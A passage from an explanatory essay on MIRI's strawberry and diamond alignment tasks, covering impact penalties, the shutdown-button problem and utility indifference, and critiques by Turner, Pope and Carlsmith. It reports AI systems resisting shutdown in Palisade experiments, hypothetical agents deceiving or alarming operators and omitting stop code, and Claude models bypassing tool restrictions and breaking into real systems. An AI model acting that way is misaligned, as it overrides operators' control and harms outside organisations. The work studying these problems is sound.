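A penalty that is too large stops the AI from starting, and one that is too small has almost no effect. The designers have a wide range to choose from, since any penalty from about 0.00001 to 0.0999 makes the quiet laboratory the best plan. Of the repairs that leave the AI as a utility maximizer, this one works best in theory, as long as the unit of change measures what people care about.

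Finding such a unit is the hard part. If it measures how much matter the AI moves, then lying to its operators adds almost nothing to the total. The designers could instead list the effects they dislike and give each one a penalty, as Soares did for the cauldron, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if somebody dies, and many more penalties that he left unwritten. A complete list would amount to a description of human values, which the strawberry task was supposed to make unnecessary.

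A ban on deception is also hard to write as a penalty. In *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from MIRI and Oxford, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would respond to such a penalty by looking for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception does not cover. They compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a design that never gives the agent an incentive to deceive.

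The designers could also measure change against what would have happened if the AI had stayed switched off. This would avoid penalizing the AI for changes that would have occurred anyway. But in that case nobody would have learned how to copy a strawberry, so the AI would be penalized if news of its achievement changed biology. It could avoid that penalty by keeping its work secret or by discrediting the scientists who reported it.

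### What "nothing else" can mean

An AI cannot literally "do nothing else." The atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and the AI's computers use electricity and give off heat. A little warm air from a cooling fan will eventually change the weather on the other side of the world, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow.

A commenter who thought the strawberry task was fair proposed a looser reading, in which Yudkowsky mainly means that the AI should not steer or directly affect the large-scale state of the world. People could put the necessary materials and equipment in a room, or in a football stadium if the AI needed more space, and the AI would work there. It would fail if it had a large direct effect outside, or an indirect effect by deliberately pushing the world toward some new state.

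This reading handles the weather well, because the AI can't predict how the fan will change next month's storms and so isn't steering them. The reading is harder to apply to effects that the AI foresees but doesn't aim at. If the AI leaves notes in the room knowing they would let people copy human tissue, it hasn't steered the world in the ordinary sense, but the consequences might be enormous. A test based on intentions also can't be graded by inspecting the plate and the stadium. Someone would have to find out why the AI acted as it did, which is the kind of question ARC hoped its reporter could answer.

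The looser reading still leaves open what an AI should do when stopping suddenly would cause harm. Soares and colleagues described an agent that is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. If it drops the controls of its heavy machinery immediately, it may hurt people nearby, but if it dismantles everything first, part of it has to keep running for days. The strawberry AI might have tanks of engineered cells that need safe disposal. Knowing when it has cleaned up enough requires the delicate notion of inaction that Soares mentioned.

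### Adding a shutdown button

With a shutdown button, the AI would not have to know when to stop, because its operators could decide. *Corrigibility* examined this idea in detail. It set out five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
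4. It builds other agents, or modifies itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility function until somebody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed score for shutting down after that. But the right score is hard to choose. Suppose the strawberry AI has a 0.999 chance of success if it keeps running, and its operators have a 10 percent chance of pressing the button. It could falsely reassure them so that they never press it, or alarm them so that the chance rises to 90 percent. Either trick takes effort that lowers its chance of success to 0.989. The table gives the expected utility for three possible shutdown scores.

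| What the AI does | Shutdown scores 0.5 | Shutdown scores 0.999 | Shutdown scores 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves honestly | 0.949 | **0.999** | 1.099 |
| Falsely reassures its operators | **0.989** | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Alarms its operators | 0.549 | 0.998 | **1.899** |

The AI behaves honestly when shutting down is worth the same to it as carrying on, but this balance doesn't last. If a fungus kills most of its plants, its chance of success may fall to 0.4 while the score for shutting down stays at 0.999. The AI then has a reason to alarm its operators so that they shut it down.

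To keep the balance, Soares and colleagues adapted a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown score plus a correction that depends on the action *a* it took beforehand:

f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*]

U_N is the normal utility function, U_S is the score for shutting down, and E is the expected value. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button and will not sacrifice any of its normal utility merely to change the chance of a press.

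They also proved that, before the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will. This causes two problems.

The agent has no reason to ensure that shutdown will work. Suppose the strawberry AI is writing software for the robots that tend its plants, and can include code that stops them when someone presses the button. Writing this code lowers its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.998. A shutdown scores 1 if the robots stop and 0.1 if they carry on.

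| | With the stop code | Without the stop code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility if nobody presses the button | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correction | −0.002 | 0.899 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The correction makes up for the entire loss from the failed shutdown, so the AI leaves the code out, and its robots keep working after it switches itself off. This violates the fourth requirement. An article on this method, called *utility indifference*, warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, as the correction does with U_S. In his 2017 talk, Soares added that such a system might approve an update that deletes every reference to the button as unused code.

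The agent also has a reason to get the button pressed after bad luck. In the paper's example, it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given that the button isn't pressed is 10. The agent reasons as though the arm prevented tails, and builds it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that its operators would press the button.

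The paper suggested that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the problem with the coin. A later commenter described a version of utility indifference that seems to fix it. In the example, Bob is walking across London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If he is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets £10 extra. The compensation depends on his situation when she presses the button, so he cannot use the button to escape bad luck that has already happened. But he will not spend even one extra minute to take a route that passes close to both places. He has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also has no reason to prepare for it being pressed, so the fourth requirement is still unmet.

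Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. They doubted that any simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and thought a solution might require abandoning utility maximization.

### Other ways to make an agent accept shutdown

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) takes the five requirements, adds a sixth, and proves that a particular agent meets them all under stated conditions. *Human Control* (2023) reanalyses utility indifference and finds that it secures only a weak form of obedience. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, including building other agents, and this is the part an engineer would most need help with.

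In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson proposed an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. It would make the strawberries because its operators had promised to shut it down afterwards. Such an AI would be willing to stop, and if it found a way to escape human control, it would use it to shut itself down. But it might frighten or hurt people to make them shut it down sooner, which is the problem in the right-hand column of the shutdown table. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

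Stuart Russell and his colleagues at CHAI prefer an AI that is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. If someone tries to switch it off, the AI concludes that it has probably misunderstood something and allows it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains MIRI's reply that the AI would do better to keep running, learn all it needs to know about what people want, and then act on its conclusions. If the designers made a mistake in how it draws those conclusions, it will confidently pursue the wrong goal and have no further reason to accept shutdown. Russell answered that, under the conditions of the original proposal, the AI would let itself be switched off.

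Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead train agents to have no preference about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiments, in which an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The training rewards it for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it has, and for having short and long games equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

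Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent does so only about half the time, and that would not change even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. A strawberry AI trained this way would not fight its operators for another week in the laboratory, but it might also decline a week they offered, even if it needed the time to finish. That drawback is acceptable in a test of safety, though a company selling such an AI might disagree.

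### Whether current models accept shutdown

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as MIRI believes. He reviews a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. A model "resisted" if it managed to keep answering. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

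Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt asked the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Telling the models that a more capable system was about to replace them also eliminated it, although an agent that valued its own survival should have resisted most in that case.

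This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and had misjudged what the user wanted. A researcher at Palisade Research, which ran the experiments, replied that misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. Resistance became more common when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight. Others argue that a model's behaviour in an obviously artificial test reveals little about what it would do if the threat were real.

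Thorstad argues more broadly that a request to stop is itself information. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on the pavement, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running might prefer to stop once people ask it to, because the request is a sign that something has gone wrong. This is a good answer if the AI cares about what people want. Thorstad thinks it is a strong further assumption that an AI would care too little to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly that assumption, since they believe nobody knows how to give a very capable AI any chosen goal, including respect for its operators.

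Models in 2026 have had more trouble with limits on a task than with shutdown. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

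More serious cases happened in security tests, where models with their usual safeguards turned off were asked to break into simulated computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

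The four break-ins are weak evidence about stopping, because Claude had reason to think that its targets were not real. The cases in which it worked around a restriction are closer to the strawberry problem. In those cases, Claude met an obstacle during an ordinary task and found a way past it when its operators would have wanted it to stop. Nobody had given it an unlimited goal or threatened to switch it off.

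## Whether these tasks are good stand-ins for the real problem

The diamond and strawberry tasks are useful only if solving them would help people align an AI that they wanted to use. The case for thinking so, pieced together from what Yudkowsky and Soares have said and written, has four premises:

1. Designers can remove the complexity of human values from the alignment problem without removing the other difficulties.
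2. The difficulties that remain make up most of the problem.
3. Pointing an AI at one simple goal is about as hard as pointing it at another.
4. What researchers learn by assuming unlimited computing power also applies to the AI systems that people train.

Someone who rejects any one of these assumptions has a reason to doubt that the tasks are good stand-ins for the real problem. For example, if some simple goals are much harder to give an AI than others, an AI could fail the strawberry test and still be safe.

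Yudkowsky's estimate that the strawberry task contains "90% of the work, if not 99%" was a guess made in conversation, but the interview that MIRI published shows what he meant. He expected the hard part to be getting a very capable AI to do any chosen thing at all, not finding a clever English sentence that describes good behaviour. He did not think alignment was impossible, and said the solution might not look very complicated to people who had a textbook from sixty years in the future. He feared that a careful design would take two years longer than a careless one, and that somebody would build the careless one first.

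People who defend the strawberry task often have in mind a use of AI they call a pivotal act. This is a large action, done with the help of a limited AI, that stops anyone else from destroying the world with a more dangerous AI. One defender wrote that the task resembles the most promising pivotal acts in kind and difficulty.

### Dogs, diamonds and strawberries

Turner seriously doubts that all goals, or even all reasonable ones, are about equally hard to give an AI. He thinks that an AI that makes lots of diamonds would probably be only a little harder to build than one that makes lots of dogs, but that one that solves the strawberry problem would be far harder. He chose dogs as the easy example because people already care about them, which shows that at least one process produces intelligent beings with that concern. No one is known to have developed the goal of copying a strawberry and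 then stopping.

This ranking does not depend on how easy a goal is to define. In another exchange, someone suggested to Turner that a dog maximizer would be harder to build than a diamond maximizer, since "dog" is a vague concept and "diamond" a precise one. Turner thought the two were about equally hard. He weakly suspected that getting an agent to care about real dogs, and not just its own sensory signals, was easier than getting it to maximize anything.

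Turner called the strawberry goal unnatural for several reasons. He thinks it would be very hard to raise a person whose main value was duplicating a strawberry, even with a deep understanding of human motivation, and he expects AI systems trained by reward to form values in a similar way. He also doubts that anyone can train a mind to be sophisticated and then have it "stop on a dime". If the task were to breed one puppy, the thoughts that led the AI to produce the first would become active again and lead it to think of a way to get a second, and it would see that it had to keep running to carry out the plan.

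He also argued that even an aligned AI would fail the strawberry test. To pass, an AI that cared about people would have to stand by while about 1.8 people died every second, or 57 million a year, and while the risk from other AI systems grew. If so, the strawberry problem might be harder than the problem it stands in for.

This last argument works against an AI that acts on its own view of what is good, but it is weaker against one that does what its operators ask. A laboratory technician who cares about other people still goes home at the end of a shift, though she might not if she knew she could end most disease by staying. The objection about raising a person is also weaker than it looks, because Soares's wording concerns what the AI does, not what it ultimately wants. An AI with many ordinary values could pass by making the strawberries on request and then stopping.

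Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Turner that a capable agent does not naturally stop. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, without building anything else that pushes harder. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* compares AI with people who seem lazy, many of whom eagerly grab resources in a board game, and most of whom have never had the chance to win a billion dollars through efforts that feel easy.

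Turner, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect a capable AI to keep going, but Turner concludes that the strawberry problem is a misleading test, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that capable AI is dangerous. The Claude models that worked around restrictions in 2026 are a reason to keep some version of the demand, since developers evidently need AI that accepts limits on a task.

### Whether human values make the problem harder

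Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2023 that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with basic notions of morality, and gave copying a strawberry without destroying the world as an example of something difficult. Pope replied that Yudkowsky was assuming alignment techniques should work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, he argued, success at instilling a behaviour depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it. People have written a great deal that demonstrates kindness, helpfulness and following instructions, but nothing that demonstrates duplicating a strawberry. Pope's argument is about which combinations of intelligence and goals training can produce, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations can exist.

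To get the strawberries, Pope would start with an AI trained on broad goals that have plenty of data, such as following instructions, doing research and not disrupting things. People would then supervise it through many steps of research on strawberries. He pointed out that the best AI systems for writing poems are general language models prompted to write one. He also thought a technique that could instill any goal equally well would be undesirable because it would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

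Vanessa Kosoy disputes that leaving out human values simplifies the problem. She describes MIRI's approach as choosing a narrow task, like the strawberries, and somehow adding corrigibility, which she considers an unnatural property that nobody has defined well even informally. She would instead have the AI learn its user's preferences, which she thinks is easier, though MIRI thinks it is harder. The AI would infer those preferences only from what the user did before the AI existed, so it could not improve its score by manipulating the user.

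The strawberry problem supports her on one point, since a full list of unwanted side effects would depend on human values. The diamond problem avoids human values, but only because a diamond maximizer would count as a success even if it killed everyone.

Language models have also changed how useful a short definition is. A commenter on Soares's reply to Turner argued that any AI with a language model inside it already understands what diamond is. The model contains facts about the crystal structure, the isotopes of carbon and the half-life of carbon-14, and the commenter thought these connected facts would be enough to find the matching concept in any other world model. The commenter drafted a reward function that counts moles of diamond, limits the share of carbon-14, leaves out bonds at crystal boundaries, and subtracts the diamond that would have existed if the AI had shut down immediately.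 A crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweller could help correct its mistakes. The commenter accepted that nobody knew how to make the trained AI want diamond rather than want to fool whatever estimates the reward.

But such a model also has a detailed concept of kindness. If understanding is no longer the obstacle, diamond has lost much of its advantage as a test goal. However, this supports Yudkowsky's view that the complexity of value was never the main difficulty, because getting an AI to want what it understands is still a problem for both goals.

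Pope thinks it is smaller than Yudkowsky believes, and he rejects the comparison with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it. It could only shape how their brains learned and what they found rewarding, which Pope compares to aiming a plane at an airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage. Training changes an AI's thinking directly, and the AI has concepts of human values during training. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* similarly argues that developers choose what a model trains on, much as breeders control their animals' environment.

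Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but that "this doesn't help much". In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they compare this to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. Asking for only the first act and correcting the typing errors makes the monkeys astronomically more likely to succeed, but they will still fail. They also think that caring in almost the right way would usually end badly, because exactly the right way is a narrow target.

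Another page of the book's online resources gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. The page also describes an online poll in which a strange being offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,739 children (1,000,000 ÷ 46). About 49 percent of more than 1,500 people declined, and when the price rose to $10,000, 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll very seriously.

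Even at face value, the poll doesn't refute Pope's claim, which is about learners that have the relevant concept during training. The people polled understand genetic fitness and don't particularly want it, but they learned the concept long after evolution had shaped their brains. The evidence from Claude in 2026, where a small amount of ethical advice greatly reduced misbehaviour in very different situations, is more relevant and favours Pope. But the researchers didn't try to make the same model care about diamonds, so the result doesn't show that human values are easier to instil than an arbitrary goal. It also doesn't show what would happen in an AI much smarter than its trainers, which is the case the monkeys are supposed to illustrate.

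### Some diamond or as much as possible

Soares complained that Turner's training story answers an easier question than MIRI's. MIRI asked for an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. Soares said that an AI that makes a little diamond doesn't meet that standard, and neither does one that probably makes a decent amount while using many resources for other things, though he granted that the second would be more progress. MIRI's theory was that anyone who could build what it asked for, even in an unrealistic model with impossible amounts of computing power, would have learned something important about pointing minds at targets in general. Soares thought that training a robot around diamonds, and hoping that some of its concern for them survived, would teach none of this even if it worked.

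Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve the maximization problem, which *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* had set aside. He compared his proposal to telling someone to solve computer vision with deep learning. That advice doesn't explain how to write good visual features by hand or how the finished network will work inside, but it is still good advice about how to build one.

The comparison with vision research is fair up to a point. Vision researchers can check a network on photographs it has never seen, but trainers cannot check in advance how an AI will behave once it is far more capable than they are. For that case, Soares wants an understanding that doesn't depend on having tried the AI first.

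Another commenter noted that nobody has demonstrated a real system that robustly maximizes any fixed utility function, even an arbitrary one. A defender of MIRI's approach answered that the diamond problem is about getting specific content into an AI's goals, not only about building a stable maximizer. The commenter suspected that a looser version, in which the AI may maximize any physical structure as long as it never switches to another, was also unsolved. The defender expected this version to be easier but agreed that nobody had solved it. MIRI can take the lack of a solution as a sign that people lack basic knowledge about goals, while Turner can take it as evidence that learning doesn't tend to produce maximizers.

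He also objects to the assumption of unlimited computing power because it encourages researchers to imagine an agent that lists every possible plan, scores each one and picks the one with the highest score. He called this "a subtle but serious trap". He thinks such an agent is basically impossible to align compared with one made of shards, partly because a search through every plan will reach the plans that the scoring method gets most wrong.

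One commenter suggested building a practical approximation of AIXI that can consult a language model. The commenter argued that such a machine would be very easy to aim because it has an explicit slot for a utility function, so anyone could make it a diamond maximizer. But if the utility function relies on the language model to recognize diamond, a thorough search for the highest score also selects for plans that the model wrongly classifies as diamond production.

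The defender replied that nobody intends to build the diamond maximizer. Solving the problem would show that researchers had become less confused about how problem-solving works, which might let them assemble powerful AI from parts they can analyse, test and limit. Chess is a good precedent, since Deep Blue used a shortened version of the search that Shannon described. Neural networks are a worse fit, because they are not shortened versions of AIXI and much of their behaviour repeats responses that worked in training. Insights from theories that assume unlimited computing power are therefore more likely to apply to systems that search through plans than to those that mostly act on learned habits.

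### Making coffee, and working in small steps

Some critics would prefer a test that people could run. One proposed the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. The critic said that the strawberry task doesn't correspond to any problem people care about, that "identical on the cellular level" is not a scientifically grounded idea, and that the limits of "nothing else" are unclear. With the coffee robot, people could easily check whether anything had changed outside the home. The critic added that if Yudkowsky was right about alignment, making coffee reliably should be just as hard.

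The reply was that a coffee-making robot could be dramatically less intelligent than an AI that could pass the strawberry test. People understand coffee-making so well that they could oversee every step, or steer the robot remotely through a camera. The coffee test would therefore leave out what makes alignment hard, which is directing an AI that does things its operators can't do or check themselves. This is a convincing objection to treating the two tests as equals. But only the coffee test could give researchers experience of failure, because failing it would just break a cup, while failing the strawberry test could destroy the world.

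Copying a strawberry may also demand less of a single mind than Yudkowsky intended. The commenter who estimated that it would take a thousand people a hundred years thought it required millions of small discoveries, not one big insight beyond human intelligence. Many of these discoveries would apply only to one species of strawberry, or even one genome, and would be of little use elsewhere in biology. Another commenter found this "really wild", suspecting that the simplest method might involve nanotechnology and that anyone who had it could probably mass-produce identical humans too. The first commenter granted that Yudkowsky probably had something like that in mind, but thought the task as he worded it could be done with an absurd amount of patient work.

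If that is right, an AI could pass without being able to take over the world, because people could give it one small experiment at a time. An engineer made the same suggestion for diamonds. The engineer would tell an AI to plan the factory, order the equipment, compare each day's construction with the plans, and clean a particular machine, instead of telling it to maximize diamonds. Fences and timers would limit the damage from mistakes.

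The defender of MIRI's approach answered that this is how MIRI imagines a sensible developer using a barely aligned AI. Developers should divide the work into pieces they can check and build the weakest AI that can do each piece. But they would have little time, and they might not understand every part of the task at the start. Other developers would also build stronger systems, and a weak AI that made strawberries safely would not protect anyone from those. On this view, the small steps solve the strawberry problem as worded but not the problem it was meant to represent.

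### Whether an imperfect AI can still be safe

In September 2025, Soares again argued for working first on how to aim an AI, when he and Yudkowsky discussed their book with Sam Harris on the *Making Sense* episode *Can We Survive AI?* He said people are not yet in a position "to bicker about where exactly to point the super intelligence," because no one is close to pointing it anywhere in a way that would last as it matured.

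The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to the book in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. In his summary, the book argues that AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange motives, that the world they like best will be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to get the world it likes best. He finds it plausible that the motives will be strange, and he accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would ruin the future.

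But he doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI that people could trust to run the future without correction, which he calls a "sovereign", following Yudkowsky. He would aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, and thinks these can have much stranger motives without causing a disaster. If he is right, the diamond maximizer is a poor stand-in for the AI that people should build, because it pushes one outcome as far as possible forever. The strawberry AI is a better stand-in, because it has to do a hard job and respect a limit.

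Carlsmith would get an AI to respect limits by giving it motives about its own actions rather than outcomes. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five later, because they are not trying to minimize the number of lies. In the same way, an AI could refuse to resist shutdown without trying to minimize resistance to shutdown overall. He thinks work on corrigibility has suffered from focusing on agents that maximize a fixed utility function, the kind of agent for which the shutdown button problem arises.

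Carlsmith admits that the two kinds of motive conflict when the AI also has to achieve something difficult. An AI that wants the strawberries and refuses to lie to its operators might mislead them using only accurate measurements. He calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, since an AI that finds one route closed will look for the most similar open one. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares partly because he expects that people can also limit an AI's options, so that it doesn't have thousands of easy routes to power.

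In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith compared imperfect motives to image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no human would make, yet classifiers work well on most new pictures. Carlsmith knew of good arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimization, but of no comparable argument about a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction. An audience member objected that classifiers don't search, whereas an AI that looks hard for the best option may find the strange cases in which its judgement fails. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason to be scared, but he hoped the problem would affect a rule for rejecting certain actions less than it would affect a goal to maximize.

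He also accused pessimists of counting only the evidence that suits them. He said that if they treated the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, they should treat the many well-behaved chatbots since then as a sign that it is easier than they thought. As of late 2025, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of an alien goal. The cases he knew of mostly involved AI systems trying to finish a task or pursuing goals that people could recognize. Claude was likewise trying to complete ordinary tasks when it evaded restrictions in 2026.

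*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, another reply to the book, returned to the strawberries. Its author, an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, asked the reader to imagine an AI about as smart and well-meaning as the author's smartest friends, then billions of copies of it running at a hundred times human speed. New copies would watch older ones for value drift. The author thought this group would probably make two cell-identical strawberries within a decade and probably not kill everyone. One billion copies would do 100 billion person-years of thinking in a year, so the 100,000 person-years in the other commenter's estimate would take about half a minute. Most of the decade would be spent on experiments and waiting for plants to grow.

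One reader guessed Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that anyone could make even a single copy reliably well-meaning. A civilization of copies might also behave differently from one copy, and might build a more powerful AI that was badly misaligned. Even if the plan could work, real developers would race ahead instead of following it. The author agreed that it would be a "deeply irresponsible plan" with a worryingly high chance of causing extinction, but didn't think anyone should be more than 90 percent sure it would fail.
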